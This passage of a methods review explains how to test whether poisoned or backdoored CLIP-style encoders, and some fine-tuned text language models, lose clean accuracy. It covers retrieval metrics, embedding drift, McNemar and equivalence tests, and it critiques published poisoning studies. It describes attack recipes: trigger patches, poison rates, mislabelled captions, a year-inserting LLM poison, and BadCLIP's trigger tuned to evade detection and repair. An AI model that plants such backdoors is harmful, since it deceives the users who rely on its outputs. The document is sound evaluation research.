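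Nearest-neighbour classification takes less compute than a probe because it trains no classifier. It gives each test image the most common label among the k labelled images with the closest embeddings. Volkov and colleagues reached 86.61% on ImageNet this way with SigLIP 2, using nine neighbours and the whole training set, but only 80.87% with 50 reference images per class. Comparing the poisoned model with the control therefore requires using the same reference images and k for both. Like a probe, this method can't detect a rotation of the image embeddings away from the text embeddings.

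### Retrieval in both directions

Retrieval tests the model as a search engine. In text-to-image retrieval, the evaluator embeds a caption, ranks all the images in a collection (the gallery) by their similarity to it, and checks where the caption's own image lands. Image-to-text retrieval ranks captions for a given image. For Q queries,

$$\text{Hit@}K=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}[\text{a correct match for query } q \text{ is among the first } K]$$

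Many papers report retrieval accuracy as Recall@K or R@K. Retrieval tests use whole sentences, so they can show damage to the model's handling of colours, numbers and settings that tests using only class names would miss. They can miss damage to categories that rarely appear in the captions. They also count an answer as wrong when the model finds a different picture that fits the caption equally well.

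Retrieval and classification results can also diverge. Singh and colleagues' seven poisoned models scored below OpenAI's checkpoint on ImageNet, but on COCO retrieval they scored 72.5% to 73.3%, against the checkpoint's 72.8%. Whatever the cause, a steady retrieval score does not show that classification accuracy is also steady.

Both K and the gallery size determine how hard the test is. With one correct match among N items, random ranking gives a Hit@K of K/N, so Hit@10 is 0.2% in a gallery of 5,000 images and 7.8% in a gallery of 128. Gallery size affects a good model's score even more. The results below use hypothetical rates in which every wrong image has a 0.2% chance of outranking the right one, independently of the others, and poisoning raises that chance to 0.22%.

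| Gallery | Hit@10, control | Hit@10, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 images | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5,000 images | 46% | 34% |

The same damage lowers the score by 12 points in the large gallery but doesn't show in the small one. This is a concern for *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), which measures utility as the average Hit@10 "over batches of images". Its test sets have about 500 and 3,900 images, but a search within a batch uses only that batch as the gallery. The paper doesn't give a separate batch size for this test. If it was 128, as in training, the task was close to the one in the top row, which would fit the clean model's score of 98.4% in one of the tests.

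A smaller K makes the test stricter. Singh and colleagues used 5,000 COCO images and counted a hit if a correct caption was among the first five. One poisoned model scored 73.1% by that measure but 48.0% with K = 1. Repairing it with the method of Bansal and colleagues lowered the first score by 3.4 points and the second by 4.2. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* uses K = 1 throughout, with 1,000 images from Flickr30k and 5,000 from COCO. COCO is usually better for detecting a loss, because strong models already score near the maximum on Flickr30k. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, a SigLIP model scores 98.0% on Flickr30k for image-to-text retrieval and 85.4% on COCO.

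Some evaluations also adjust the similarities before ranking, as *MoE-ViE* does by reweighting its retrieval results. Any such adjustment has to apply to both models or to neither.

### Comparing the embeddings directly

All the tests so far reduce the model's output to right and wrong answers. An evaluator can also feed the same images to the poisoned model and the control and measure how far their embeddings differ:

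$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\cos\big(f_{\text{poisoned}}(x_i),\,f_{\text{control}}(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

The same formula works for captions, using the text encoders. D is 0 if the embeddings did not move and 1 if the two embeddings are at right angles on average. D needs no labels and responds to changes too small to change the model's answer.

D can be large even when clean accuracy hasn't changed. If training applies the same rotation R to the image and text embeddings, the similarity between any image x and caption u stays the same, because $\cos(Rf(x),Rg(u))=\cos(f(x),g(u))$. Zero-shot and retrieval scores therefore don't change, however far the embeddings move. Singh and colleagues came close to demonstrating this with their repair method, which deliberately pushes a model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned version, to a target average squared distance of 2.15. For vectors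 of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the average cosine at that target is about −0.08, slightly past a right angle. ImageNet accuracy still fell by only about four points in most cases.

Even a small shift in a model's embeddings can change many predicted labels if it is in the wrong direction, because an image's similarities to competing class descriptions may differ by only a few hundredths.

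Yang, He and colleagues compared their poisoned encoders with encoders trained on clean data. Over five runs on one dataset, the average distance was 0.103 for texts and 0.094 for images, while Hit@10 stayed close to the clean model's. They conclude in the main text that the image encoder changes more, but these five-run results, from their appendix, suggest that the text encoder does. They don't report the distance between two clean models trained with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of these distances came from the poison.

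A second clean control would supply that baseline. The evaluator can also avoid the rotation problem by comparing each model's image-text similarities instead of its raw embeddings:

$$D_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big|\cos\big(f_{\text{poisoned}}(x_i),g_{\text{poisoned}}(u_j)\big)-\cos\big(f_{\text{control}}(x_i),g_{\text{control}}(u_j)\big)\Big|$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_m$ are captions or class descriptions. A shared rotation leaves this number at zero. It still measures change rather than harm, so it can help explain a loss of accuracy but can't replace testing for one.

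### A minimal set of measurements

An evaluator with limited time could run the following on both models, with every setting fixed in advance.

| Measurement | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with published class names and an average over several templates | It allows comparison with other papers, and its size makes small differences easier to detect. |
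| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | The classes are the same, so a larger loss here than on ImageNet points to weaker robustness to a change of style. |
| Mean accuracy per class on about five other datasets where the control is well away from chance and from 100% | ImageNet leaves out many concepts, and a dataset at the floor or ceiling would only dilute the average. |
| Hit@1 in both directions on 5,000 COCO images, ranked as one gallery | It tests whole captions, and the large gallery keeps the task hard. |
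| A linear probe on ImageNet, with the same training images and settings for both models | If zero-shot accuracy falls and the probe's doesn't, the likely fault is in the text encoder or in its match with the images. |
| Change in image-text similarities, with a second clean control as the baseline | It can reveal changes that haven't yet flipped any answers. |

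## Deciding whether a difference is negligible

A poisoned model and its control will almost never get the same score, even if the poison did nothing. Part of the gap comes from which images are in the test, and part comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which produce a slightly different model every time. Before blaming a gap on the poison, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap to expect from chance alone.

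### Chance in the test images

A test set is a sample of the pictures a model might meet. If a model would get a share p of all such pictures right, its score on m random ones has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of

$$\text{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

An accuracy of 59% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of 0.22 points. If two scores have independent errors, the squares of their standard errors add, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.31 points. The drop from 59.6% to 58.4% in Bansal and colleagues' experiment is nearly four times that. If the two models were equally accurate, chance in the selection of images would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 tries, so their accuracy almost certainly differs, whatever the cause. On a test of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference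 would be 2.2 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

The calculation is too cautious, because both models take the same test. An image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference at all. McNemar's test therefore uses only the images that exactly one model gets right. If only the control gets b images right and only the poisoned model gets c images right, then

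$$S=\frac{b-c}{m},\qquad \text{SE}(S)\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{m},\qquad z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the models are equally accurate, each of the b + c images is as likely to favour one as the other. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that equally accurate models would produce a value that extreme in 5% of tests.

Suppose 2,800 images are classified correctly only by the control and 2,200 only by the poisoned model (invented numbers). The side effect is again 1.2 points, but its standard error is now 0.14 points and z is 8.5. The table shows how the standard error and z change with the amount of disagreement between the models (all values are calculated).

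| Images that only one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 1.2-point drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 points | 19.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 points | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 points | 6.0 |
| 24,200 | 0.31 points | 3.9 |

The last row is roughly what two models with unrelated errors would give, which is why it matches the earlier figure. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers have to use that cautious figure, although reporting b and c as well would take only one line.

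### Chance in the training run

McNemar's test compares two trained models, which is enough for a developer choosing between two checkpoints. A claim about the effect of poisoning has to hold across training runs. One pair of models can't support that claim, because two runs on clean data would also differ from each other.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated what happens when researchers ignore the variation between training runs. They computed 95% intervals by resampling the test items while keeping the trained models fixed. When the runs differed a lot, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Averaging over more runs didn't help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

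A single run can even show a difference in the wrong direction. *DISCOVER* (2026) compares a proposed method of choosing training examples for a multimodal model with random choice. With 5% of the data, random choice did better in the first run, but over three runs the proposed method averaged 12.93 (standard deviation 2.29) and random choice 9.96 (standard deviation 1.35). The paper reports this variation between runs separately from the uncertainty due to test items, so readers can see which is larger.

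Few papers publish results from repeated CLIP runs. Two cover training from scratch. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* trained two model designs with three seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) lists ImageNet scores of 63.28% and 63.67% for what appear to be two runs of one recipe on LAION-400M. Other papers started from released weights. *KALE* (2026) ran a recipe that aligns CLIP with DINOv2, another image encoder, seven times, and *MonoIR-RS* (2026) tuned OpenAI's CLIP three times on infrared remote-sensing images.

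Two older papers on other kinds of models report more runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) fine-tuned image classifiers on ImageNet with 50 seeds, and *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) used 10 seeds for each of several vision-and-language tasks.

| Source | Training | Score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* | CLIP from scratch | Average of 30 zero-shot tasks | 0.27 and 0.40 points |
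| *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* | CLIP from scratch | ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.28 points (calculated from two scores) |
| *KALE* | Alignment of CLIP with DINOv2 | Average of 11 zero-shot sets | 0.41 points |
| *KALE* | The same runs | Retrieval | 0.10 points |
| *MonoIR-RS* | Fine-tuning of CLIP | Average of six retrieval scores | 0.02 points |
| *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* | Fine-tuning of classifiers | ImageNet | About 0.1 points |
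| *Learning More May Not Be Better* | Vision-and-language models | Image retrieval on Flickr30k | 0.87 points |

For CLIP trained from scratch, a spread of about 0.3 or 0.4 points between runs seems a reasonable guess. Runs that share a checkpoint can be much closer together. However, the 0.02-point spread in *MonoIR-RS* understates the variation because it is for an average of six scores, one of which ranged from 18.53% to 18.76%. The seven *KALE* runs also differed in their minimum learning rate, so their spread may not be due to chance alone.

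A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the calculated 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

The evaluator should also check what the seed changed between runs. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which trained LLaVA-type models, the seed set the starting weights but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs therefore used the same example order, and the paper rightly calls the spread across them a lower bound. In a poisoning experiment, the choice of which examples the attacker alters is also random, so it should vary between runs too.

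Repeating training with different random seeds doesn't measure how much results vary between laboratories. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) retrained CLIP models on published selections of web data and got accuracies that differed from the published ones by up to about 1%, mainly because only 119 million of the 128 million examples could still be downloaded.

### How the two kinds of chance overlap

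Adding the variation between runs to the standard error from the test images counts some of the noise twice when the runs share a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that repeated runs of a classifier can differ substantially in accuracy on the test set but hardly at all on the wider population of images it was drawn from. Much of the spread between runs therefore comes from which test images each run happens to get right.

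Knopov and Shvai give an example with 25 language models that differ only in the randomness of their pretraining. On a sentiment test of 872 sentences, 82% were classified correctly by every model. The models' scores varied much less than the standard error formula predicts, because the formula estimates variation across new samples of sentences and these models were all tested on the same ones. Adding the variance from sampling sentences to the variance between models would have called for 20 runs per method instead of five.

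An evaluator needs only the observed spread between runs to judge a claim about a fixed benchmark. A claim about new images also has to account for the uncertainty from the test items, which training more models won't remove.

### Why "not significantly lower" does not mean "equal"

A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. With few runs or few images, it will seldom detect a difference even if one exists. Carlini and Terzis report that none of their poisoned models was statistically significantly less accurate, but how informative this is depends on how small a difference their test could detect.

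A small difference in average accuracy can be weak evidence that two models perform equally well. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares several versions of a recognition system on ImageNet-R, each trained with three seeds. Two versions differed by only 0.03 points in average accuracy, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.79 to +1.72 points. The data are compatible with no difference and also with a loss of a point and a half, and the paper doesn't claim that the versions perform equally well.

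An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the difference is small. It has four steps:

1. Before training anything, choose a margin δ, the largest loss that will still count as negligible.
2. Train n controls and n poisoned models, and let S be the difference between the two average accuracies.
3. Compute the 90% interval for S.
4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ.

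The interval is

$$S\ \pm\ t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{control}}^2+s_{\text{poisoned}}^2}{n}}$$

The two s values are the standard deviations between runs. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and shrinks as the number of runs grows, from 2.13 with three runs per arm to 1.73 with ten. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of δ or more and one against a gain of δ or more. Someone who only wants to rule out a loss can drop the second test and check that the upper end of the interval is below δ.

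The table assumes an invented spread of 0.3 points in both arms and a margin of 0.5 points.

| Runs per arm | 90% interval around S | Largest observed loss that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.88 points | none |
| 3 | ±0.52 points | none |
| 5 | ±0.35 points | 0.15 points |
| 10 | ±0.23 points | 0.27 points |
| 20 | ±0.16 points | 0.34 points |

With three runs per arm, the experiment can't show equivalence even if the two averages are identical. Ten runs per arm can show it even if the averages differ slightly by chance.

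A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229. This interval excludes zero, so one system probably got better ratings, but it also lies inside the margin, so the systems met the test's criterion for equivalence.

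### How many runs it takes

Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs per arm that gives an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. In the simplest version,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\ \approx\ \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the true standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.3 points and a margin of 0.5, this gives seven runs per arm, and their correction for small samples raises it to eight. A margin of 0.25 points takes 26. If the poison really does cost 0.2 points, the 0.5-point margin takes about 14 runs per arm, because less of the margin is left for chance (all calculated). They advise rounding any answer below five up to five.

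They also tested the method on small image classifiers trained with two different optimisers, ten runs each. The average accuracies differed by 0.02 points, and the 90% interval for the difference, from −0.80 to +0.77, fell inside a one-point margin. They then repeated the test on every subset of two or three of the ten matched pairs of runs, and established equivalence in only 3% or 4% of these subsets.

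The formula needs a value for σ, which usually has to come from a pilot of four to six runs per arm. In an experiment with 1,000 runs of one classifier, using the pilot's estimate made about two thirds of the follow-up experiments too small, and the follow-ups passed 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Using the upper end of a confidence range for the variance raised the pass rate to 78% to 80% but required about 50% more runs. No formula protects against rare failures, though. If one training run in fifty collapses, five runs per arm will probably contain no collapse, and the test will pass despite the problem.

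Training the poisoned model and its control with the same seed may reduce the number of runs needed. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* compared two CLIP designs. The differences within matched pairs had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, compared with about 0.48 (calculated) for unrelated runs. Matching might help more in a poisoning comparison, because a poisoned model has more in common with its control than those two designs had with each other. Whether or not it reduces the number of runs, an evaluator who trains matched pairs should analyse the differences within the pairs.

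Few groups can train CLIP from scratch 16 times. A group with one run per arm can still report the result of McNemar's test and say that it applies only to those two models.

### Choosing the margin

Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change what someone does. In one comparison, they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 on their quality score would not justify using a new sampling method that was more complicated than the standard one.

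Other papers derive the margin from the data. The audio study compared its margin of 0.25 rating points with a common threshold for practical importance, half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used twice a tolerance measured in its own results. Such rules are easy to apply, but a margin based on noise widens as the measurement gets noisier. On one language test, Knopov and Shvai found a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs. Half of that would permit a loss of about three points, and a one-point margin would require 636 runs per arm, so it is more sensible to use a different test.

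For ImageNet, the margin should arguably be no larger than half a point. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* observes that computer vision researchers widely regard a 0.5% difference on ImageNet as significant, even as a reason to publish, so it is hard to call a loss of that size negligible.

The same margin for a negligible difference won't suit every test. Losing half a percentage point means a quarter more errors for a model with 98% accuracy, but about one in 38 fewer correct answers for a model with 19% accuracy. The number of images matters too, since half a point is 5,000 extra mistakes in a million images.

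The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because someone who knows that accuracy fell by 1.2 points can choose a margin of 1.5 and call the drop negligible. Publishing the interval next to the margin lets readers apply a margin of their own. A reader who thought 0.2 rating points mattered would reject the audio study's claim of equivalence.

### Many benchmarks at once

Running more significance tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If poisoning had no effect, 36 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 84% of the time (calculated). With equivalence tests, the risk is missing a real loss. An evaluator who runs many and reports only those that pass will sometimes call a real loss negligible. A claim that every benchmark is within its margin needs no correction for multiple tests, but every benchmark must pass its equivalence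 test.

Averaging all benchmarks into one score removes the need to judge each benchmark separately, but it can hide differences on individual datasets. In one comparison by Knopov and Shvai, two methods differed by less than 0.006 on the average of five datasets, while the differences on single datasets ranged from −0.012 to +0.028.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) checked for side effects on a larger scale than most, though only in text-only language models. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones that trained the models to insert a chosen item, such as a year, into their answers to one kind of task. For the poison that inserts a year, they scored each model before and after on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Over the 36 pairs of model and benchmark, the mean absolute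 change was 1.0 point, and the largest change was a rise of 3.4 points. The paper reports 16 rises, but its table contains 17. The summary below uses the table's figures and treats the 12 models as independent.

| Benchmark | Rises | Falls | Mean change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 | 9 | −0.4 points | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 7 | −0.2 points | −0.9 to +0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9 | 3 | +0.9 points | +0.1 to +1.8 |

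Sun and colleagues attribute the mix of rises and falls to random fluctuation. The near-even split is evidence against a large general decline. An average loss of more than one point across these models looks unlikely on any of the three benchmarks, though the intervals are probably too narrow because several models belong to the same family. The overall mean rose by 0.1 points, with a small fall on MMLU and a larger rise on ARC-Challenge.

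The mean absolute change is weak evidence either way because it ignores direction. Pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.25 points would also give a mean absolute change of about 1.0.

The evidence is weaker for single models. Sun and colleagues conclude that scores drop by at most 1 point, but their table has seven larger drops, the largest being 2.4 points for Gemma-2-9B on HellaSwag. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so that drop is roughly four standard errors even by the cautious formula, and the choice of questions can't plausibly explain it.

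The poison may not explain the difference either, because each poisoned model was compared with the same model before any fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues trained all of Gemma-2-9B's weights on the poisoned data, instead of a small set of added weights, its HellaSwag score rose by 0.2 points. But the attack also succeeded far less often with that method, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the poison from that of the training method. Twelve control models, fine-tuned on only the 1,000 ordinary examples, would have separated the two. At the half hour per run that the paper reports, they would have added about six hours on one graphics processor to a project that used 275.

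## Results for CLIP and other contrastive models

Most of the published evidence on CLIP-style models comes from six studies, which generally report that poisoned models perform about as well on clean inputs as unpoisoned ones. Only two of the six report a clean control's score. Three trained models from scratch, and the other three poisoned a released checkpoint.

### Training from scratch

Carlini and Terzis trained more models than any of the later studies. Their CLIP models had a ResNet-50 image encoder and were trained on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions or 15 million pairs from YFCC, another set of captioned web photographs. They could plant only one backdoor per model, so they trained 32 models at each of three poison rates on the smaller dataset. At 0.01%, or 300 images, the attack succeeded about half the time. Targeted poisoning required only 32 models in total, because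 one model can be poisoned for several targets. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million caused the chosen image to be mislabeled in 40% of cases, and 15 pairs in 15 million did so in 20%.

They claim in one sentence that no poisoned model was significantly less accurate, but they report no accuracies for either poisoned or clean models. If they compared each poisoned model with one clean model on ImageNet, at an accuracy of about 19%, a loss would be significant only if it reached roughly half a percentage point (by the cautious formula). In that case, every poisoned model could have lost a few tenths of a point without contradicting the claim.

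The claim is also slightly better than that kind of test should produce. Among 96 backdoored models, a test at the 5% level should flag two or three as worse by chance, even if the poison did nothing. Carlini and Terzis may have used a stricter threshold or pooled the models. Pooling would make the claim much stronger, because if runs differ by about 0.3 points, comparing the averages of 32 poisoned and 32 clean models would detect a loss of about 0.15 points. Unfortunately, they don't report the averages, although they had already used about 10,000 GPU-hours on the backdoored models.

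The table gives the attack and clean accuracy for each of the four models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch. The last column covers four more models trained on the same poisoned data with a defence called anti-backdoor learning, which tries to spot poisoned examples during training and unlearn them. The defence hardly weakened these attacks.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with the failed defence |
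|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 19.06% | 99.94% | 18.44% |
| Noise blended over the whole image | 18.33% | 99.45% | 19.39% |
| Slight warping of the image | 18.83% | 99.17% | 19.75% |
| Patch of noise on images that already had banana captions | 19.33% | 83.58% | 19.01% |

These results give no good reason to think that one trigger lowers clean accuracy more than another. The model with blended noise has the lowest score in the first column, but the four scores there have a standard deviation of 0.42 points (calculated), about as much as separate CLIP runs differ. With the defence, that model moved from last place to second, and the two patch attacks fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

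Without a clean control, the combined effect of all four attacks on clean accuracy is also unknown. Bansal and colleagues may have had a control in the clean model they used to compare embedding distances. If that model used the same training recipe, its ImageNet score would be the missing baseline. Their linear probe on the model with the patch trigger also lacks a baseline. The probe reached about 40% on clean images, while the attack succeeded on 89.8% of triggered ones, but there is no score from a probe on a clean model for comparison.

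### Poisoned captions, with a control

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, a study of attacks that alter captions but not images, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of models trained from scratch. They trained ResNet-50 models for ten epochs on one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and, separately, on one million from YFCC. For each dataset, they also trained a model without any attack.

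They tested three attacks. The targeted attack tied 24 images to wrong classes with 35 false captions each, for a total of 840 poisoned pairs (0.084%). The other two planted backdoors in the text encoder, with a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. Both backdoors were meant to make the model return pictures of boats for any search query containing the trigger. The word backdoor used 100 poisoned pairs (0.01%). The sentence backdoor used 50 boat images, which makes 250 pairs (0.025%) if each image again received five captions.

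For each attack, Yao and colleagues compared their own method of writing the false captions with a simpler one, for a total of six poisoned models per dataset. For the targeted attack, the simpler method was that of Yang and colleagues. The table gives each model's side effect, calculated from the published accuracies. The control scored 33.43% after training on Conceptual Captions and 11.01% after training on YFCC.

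| Attack | Captions | Loss with Conceptual Captions | Loss with YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Simple | 1.91 points | 1.52 points |
| Targeted | Optimised | 1.20 points | 1.99 points |
| Trigger word | Simple | 1.52 points | 0.41 points |
| Trigger word | Optimised | 1.40 points | 1.29 points |
| Trigger sentence | Simple | 0.98 points | 1.18 points |
| Trigger sentence | Optimised | −1.24 points | 0.57 points |
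| Average | | 0.96 points | 1.16 points |

Eleven of the twelve poisoned models scored below their control, and the average loss was about a point. That loss is not negligible at these accuracy levels, although Yao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as maintained. On YFCC, the poisoned models lost about a tenth of the control's correct answers.

The twelve losses are weaker evidence than they look, however, because each group of six poisoned models shares one control. If that control scored high by chance, all six would appear damaged. If poisoning had no effect on accuracy, the control would still differ from the poisoned models' average by at least this much, in either direction, nearly half the time on Conceptual Captions and about one time in eight on YFCC (calculated from the scores, assuming a bell curve). Neither result is convincing alone, but both controls scored above their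 poisoned models' average, which makes a real loss somewhat more likely. Three or four more clean runs per dataset would have done much to settle the question.

Yao and colleagues measured clean accuracy as zero-shot classification on the validation split of Conceptual Captions, which has captions but no class labels. The score therefore depends on how they assigned the images to classes, so 33% on this test is not comparable with 19% on ImageNet. For the YFCC models, the test also partly measures how well they generalize to images from a different collection than their training data.

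The one gain in the table is also somewhat doubtful. The model with optimised sentence captions scored 1.24 points higher than its control and 2.22 points higher than the model with simple sentence captions. Both models learned from a million pairs, of which perhaps 250 were poisoned. Such a small change is unlikely to improve a model by two points, so scores probably vary between runs with this recipe by more than the 0.3 or 0.4 points typical of larger runs.

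### Tuning a released model for image search

Yang and colleagues ran the other study with a proper control. They started from OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. A ViT, or vision transformer, is a network that cuts the image into square tiles and processes them as a sequence. B is the base network size (L is large), and 32 is the width of a tile in pixels. The team fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on clean data and, in separate runs, on data with mismatched captions.

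The first dataset combined Flickr30k with half of PASCAL, a small image set with 20 classes, and the test used the other half of PASCAL. The second was COCO. On the first dataset, one attack paired captions about sheep with a single aeroplane picture, another paired them with aeroplane pictures in general, and a third added a second false link, from sofas to birds. The COCO attacks followed the same plan with other classes. The poison rates were 0.08% and 0.24% for one concept, and 0.16% and 0.52% for two.

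| Hit@10 | Clean control | One target image | One target class | Two target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, finding the caption | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Flickr-PASCAL, finding the image | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 91.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| COCO, finding the image | 83.6% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

The Flickr-PASCAL scores stayed within half a point of the control when the attack targeted one concept, but fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points when it targeted two. If each of the roughly 500 test images counted as one query, the 2.6-point drop means the model failed to match 13 more images to their captions. That drop is about 2.5 standard errors, using a conservative formula, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain it.

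The attacker may have intended some of this loss, because the test set includes the sheep and sofa classes under attack. When a search for sheep returns aeroplanes, they can push the correct picture out of the top ten. If the 20 classes are equally common, a tenth of the image searches use captions about sheep or sofas, and failures in 17% of those searches would account for the whole 1.7-point fall. Scoring the 16 classes that the attack didn't involve would separate the intended damage from the side effect, but the paper reports only overall figures.

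The COCO results are harder to believe. All three poisoned models beat the control on both tasks, by 2.3 to 3.0 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models are as useful as the clean one or even better. A weak control run, or one with slightly different conditions, is a more likely explanation than a benefit from poisoning. False captions shouldn't make a model better at matching captions, and half a percent of extra pairs adds too little training to explain gains of this size. The three poisoned models also score within 0.7 points of one another on each task, so the control is the outlier. Each dataset had only one control, so the Flickr-PASCAL comparison has the same weakness, and a weak control there would have hidden some of the loss.

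### One poisoning recipe on several encoders

Singh and colleagues cover the most architectures and report their poisoned models' scores before any repair. They used the same recipe, with a poison rate of 0.5%, on ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and a SigLIP model, and a stronger version of it on a large vision transformer. The table shows the two encoders with the most results. The last row shows results for Liang and colleagues' trigger, which works differently from the others.

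| Trigger | ResNet-50, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, attack success | ViT-B/32, clean accuracy | ViT-B/32, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 57.5% | 99.2% | 59.6% | 89.9% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 57.6% | 99.8% | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| Noise over the whole image | 57.7% | 99.4% | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 57.6% | 95.6% | 59.7% | 99.8% |
| Pale triangles | 57.4% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 99.7% |
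| Text like a watermark | 56.9% | 95.6% | 59.3% | 99.8% |
| Slight warping | 57.7% | 99.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Patch optimised on the model | 58.6% | 98.8% | 59.9% | 95.0% |

On ResNet-50, the models poisoned with six of the seven ordinary triggers had clean accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. Changing the target from "banana" to "refrigerator" or "strawberry" also made no difference, with clean accuracies of 57.5% and 57.6%. The drop from the checkpoint's 59.6% was therefore about the same for all these models, and it could have come from the fine-tuning they shared or from an effect common to every poison.

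The watermark text is the exception, with clean accuracy about 0.7 points below the other six. But on ViT-B/32 the same trigger ranked in the middle. This is evidence against the idea that text triggers do more harm because some clean photographs also contain lettering. Noise over the whole image tied for the best of the ordinary triggers on ResNet-50 and came last on ViT-B/32. If some triggers inherently reduced clean accuracy more than others, their rankings on the two models should be more similar.

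The ViT-B/32 model with the lowest ImageNet accuracy also had the lowest attack success rate, at 50.9%, so a weaker attack does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy less. This model also scored lowest on COCO retrieval, with 71.3% against 71.8% to 72.9% for the others, so its low ImageNet score may reflect a somewhat worse model and not just unlucky test images. However, another table in the paper gives 59.3% clean accuracy and 51.5% attack success for what appears to be the same encoder and trigger. The 0.7-point difference in clean accuracy is more than half the spread between the best and worst models on this encoder, which is a reason for caution when explaining half-point gaps in these results.

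Singh and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that bears indirectly on the missing control. They poisoned a ResNet-50 model, repaired it, and then poisoned it again. Clean accuracy was 53.5% before the second poisoning and 53.7% after it, while attack success rose from almost zero to 98.0%. If the poison itself had caused the original two-point drop, the second poisoning should arguably have lowered accuracy too. The result fits better with the first drop coming from training OpenAI's model on new and less varied data, a shift that had largely happened by the second round. However, this was a single run, and the clean pairs used in the second poisoning could have reversed some of the damage from the repair, masking a loss from the poison.

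Singh and colleagues report two results for each of the other encoders. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, uses a ViT-B/16 encoder and scored 74.7% with the watermark text and 74.8% with the striped patch. ViT-L/14, with 336-by-336-pixel input images, scored 73.7% and 73.5%, respectively. All four attacks succeeded on more than 99% of ImageNet images. The paper gives the unpoisoned checkpoint's score only for ResNet-50, so these results show that accurate models can carry a backdoor but not how much poisoning changed their clean accuracy.

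Singh and colleagues also trained one model from scratch on a million image-text pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 5.9%, and the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time. There is no clean control to show whether poisoning lowered this model's accuracy, which was too low to fall much further.

### A trigger designed to change the model less

Liang and colleagues designed their attack, BadCLIP, to make only small changes to the model's weights, mainly so that it would escape detection and survive repair. They assume that the attacker has the released model and controls the poisoned training. Before that training starts, the attacker adjusts the trigger until images containing it lie close to the target class's captions and real photographs in the embedding space, so the training needs to change the weights less. This suggests that clean accuracy should also suffer less.

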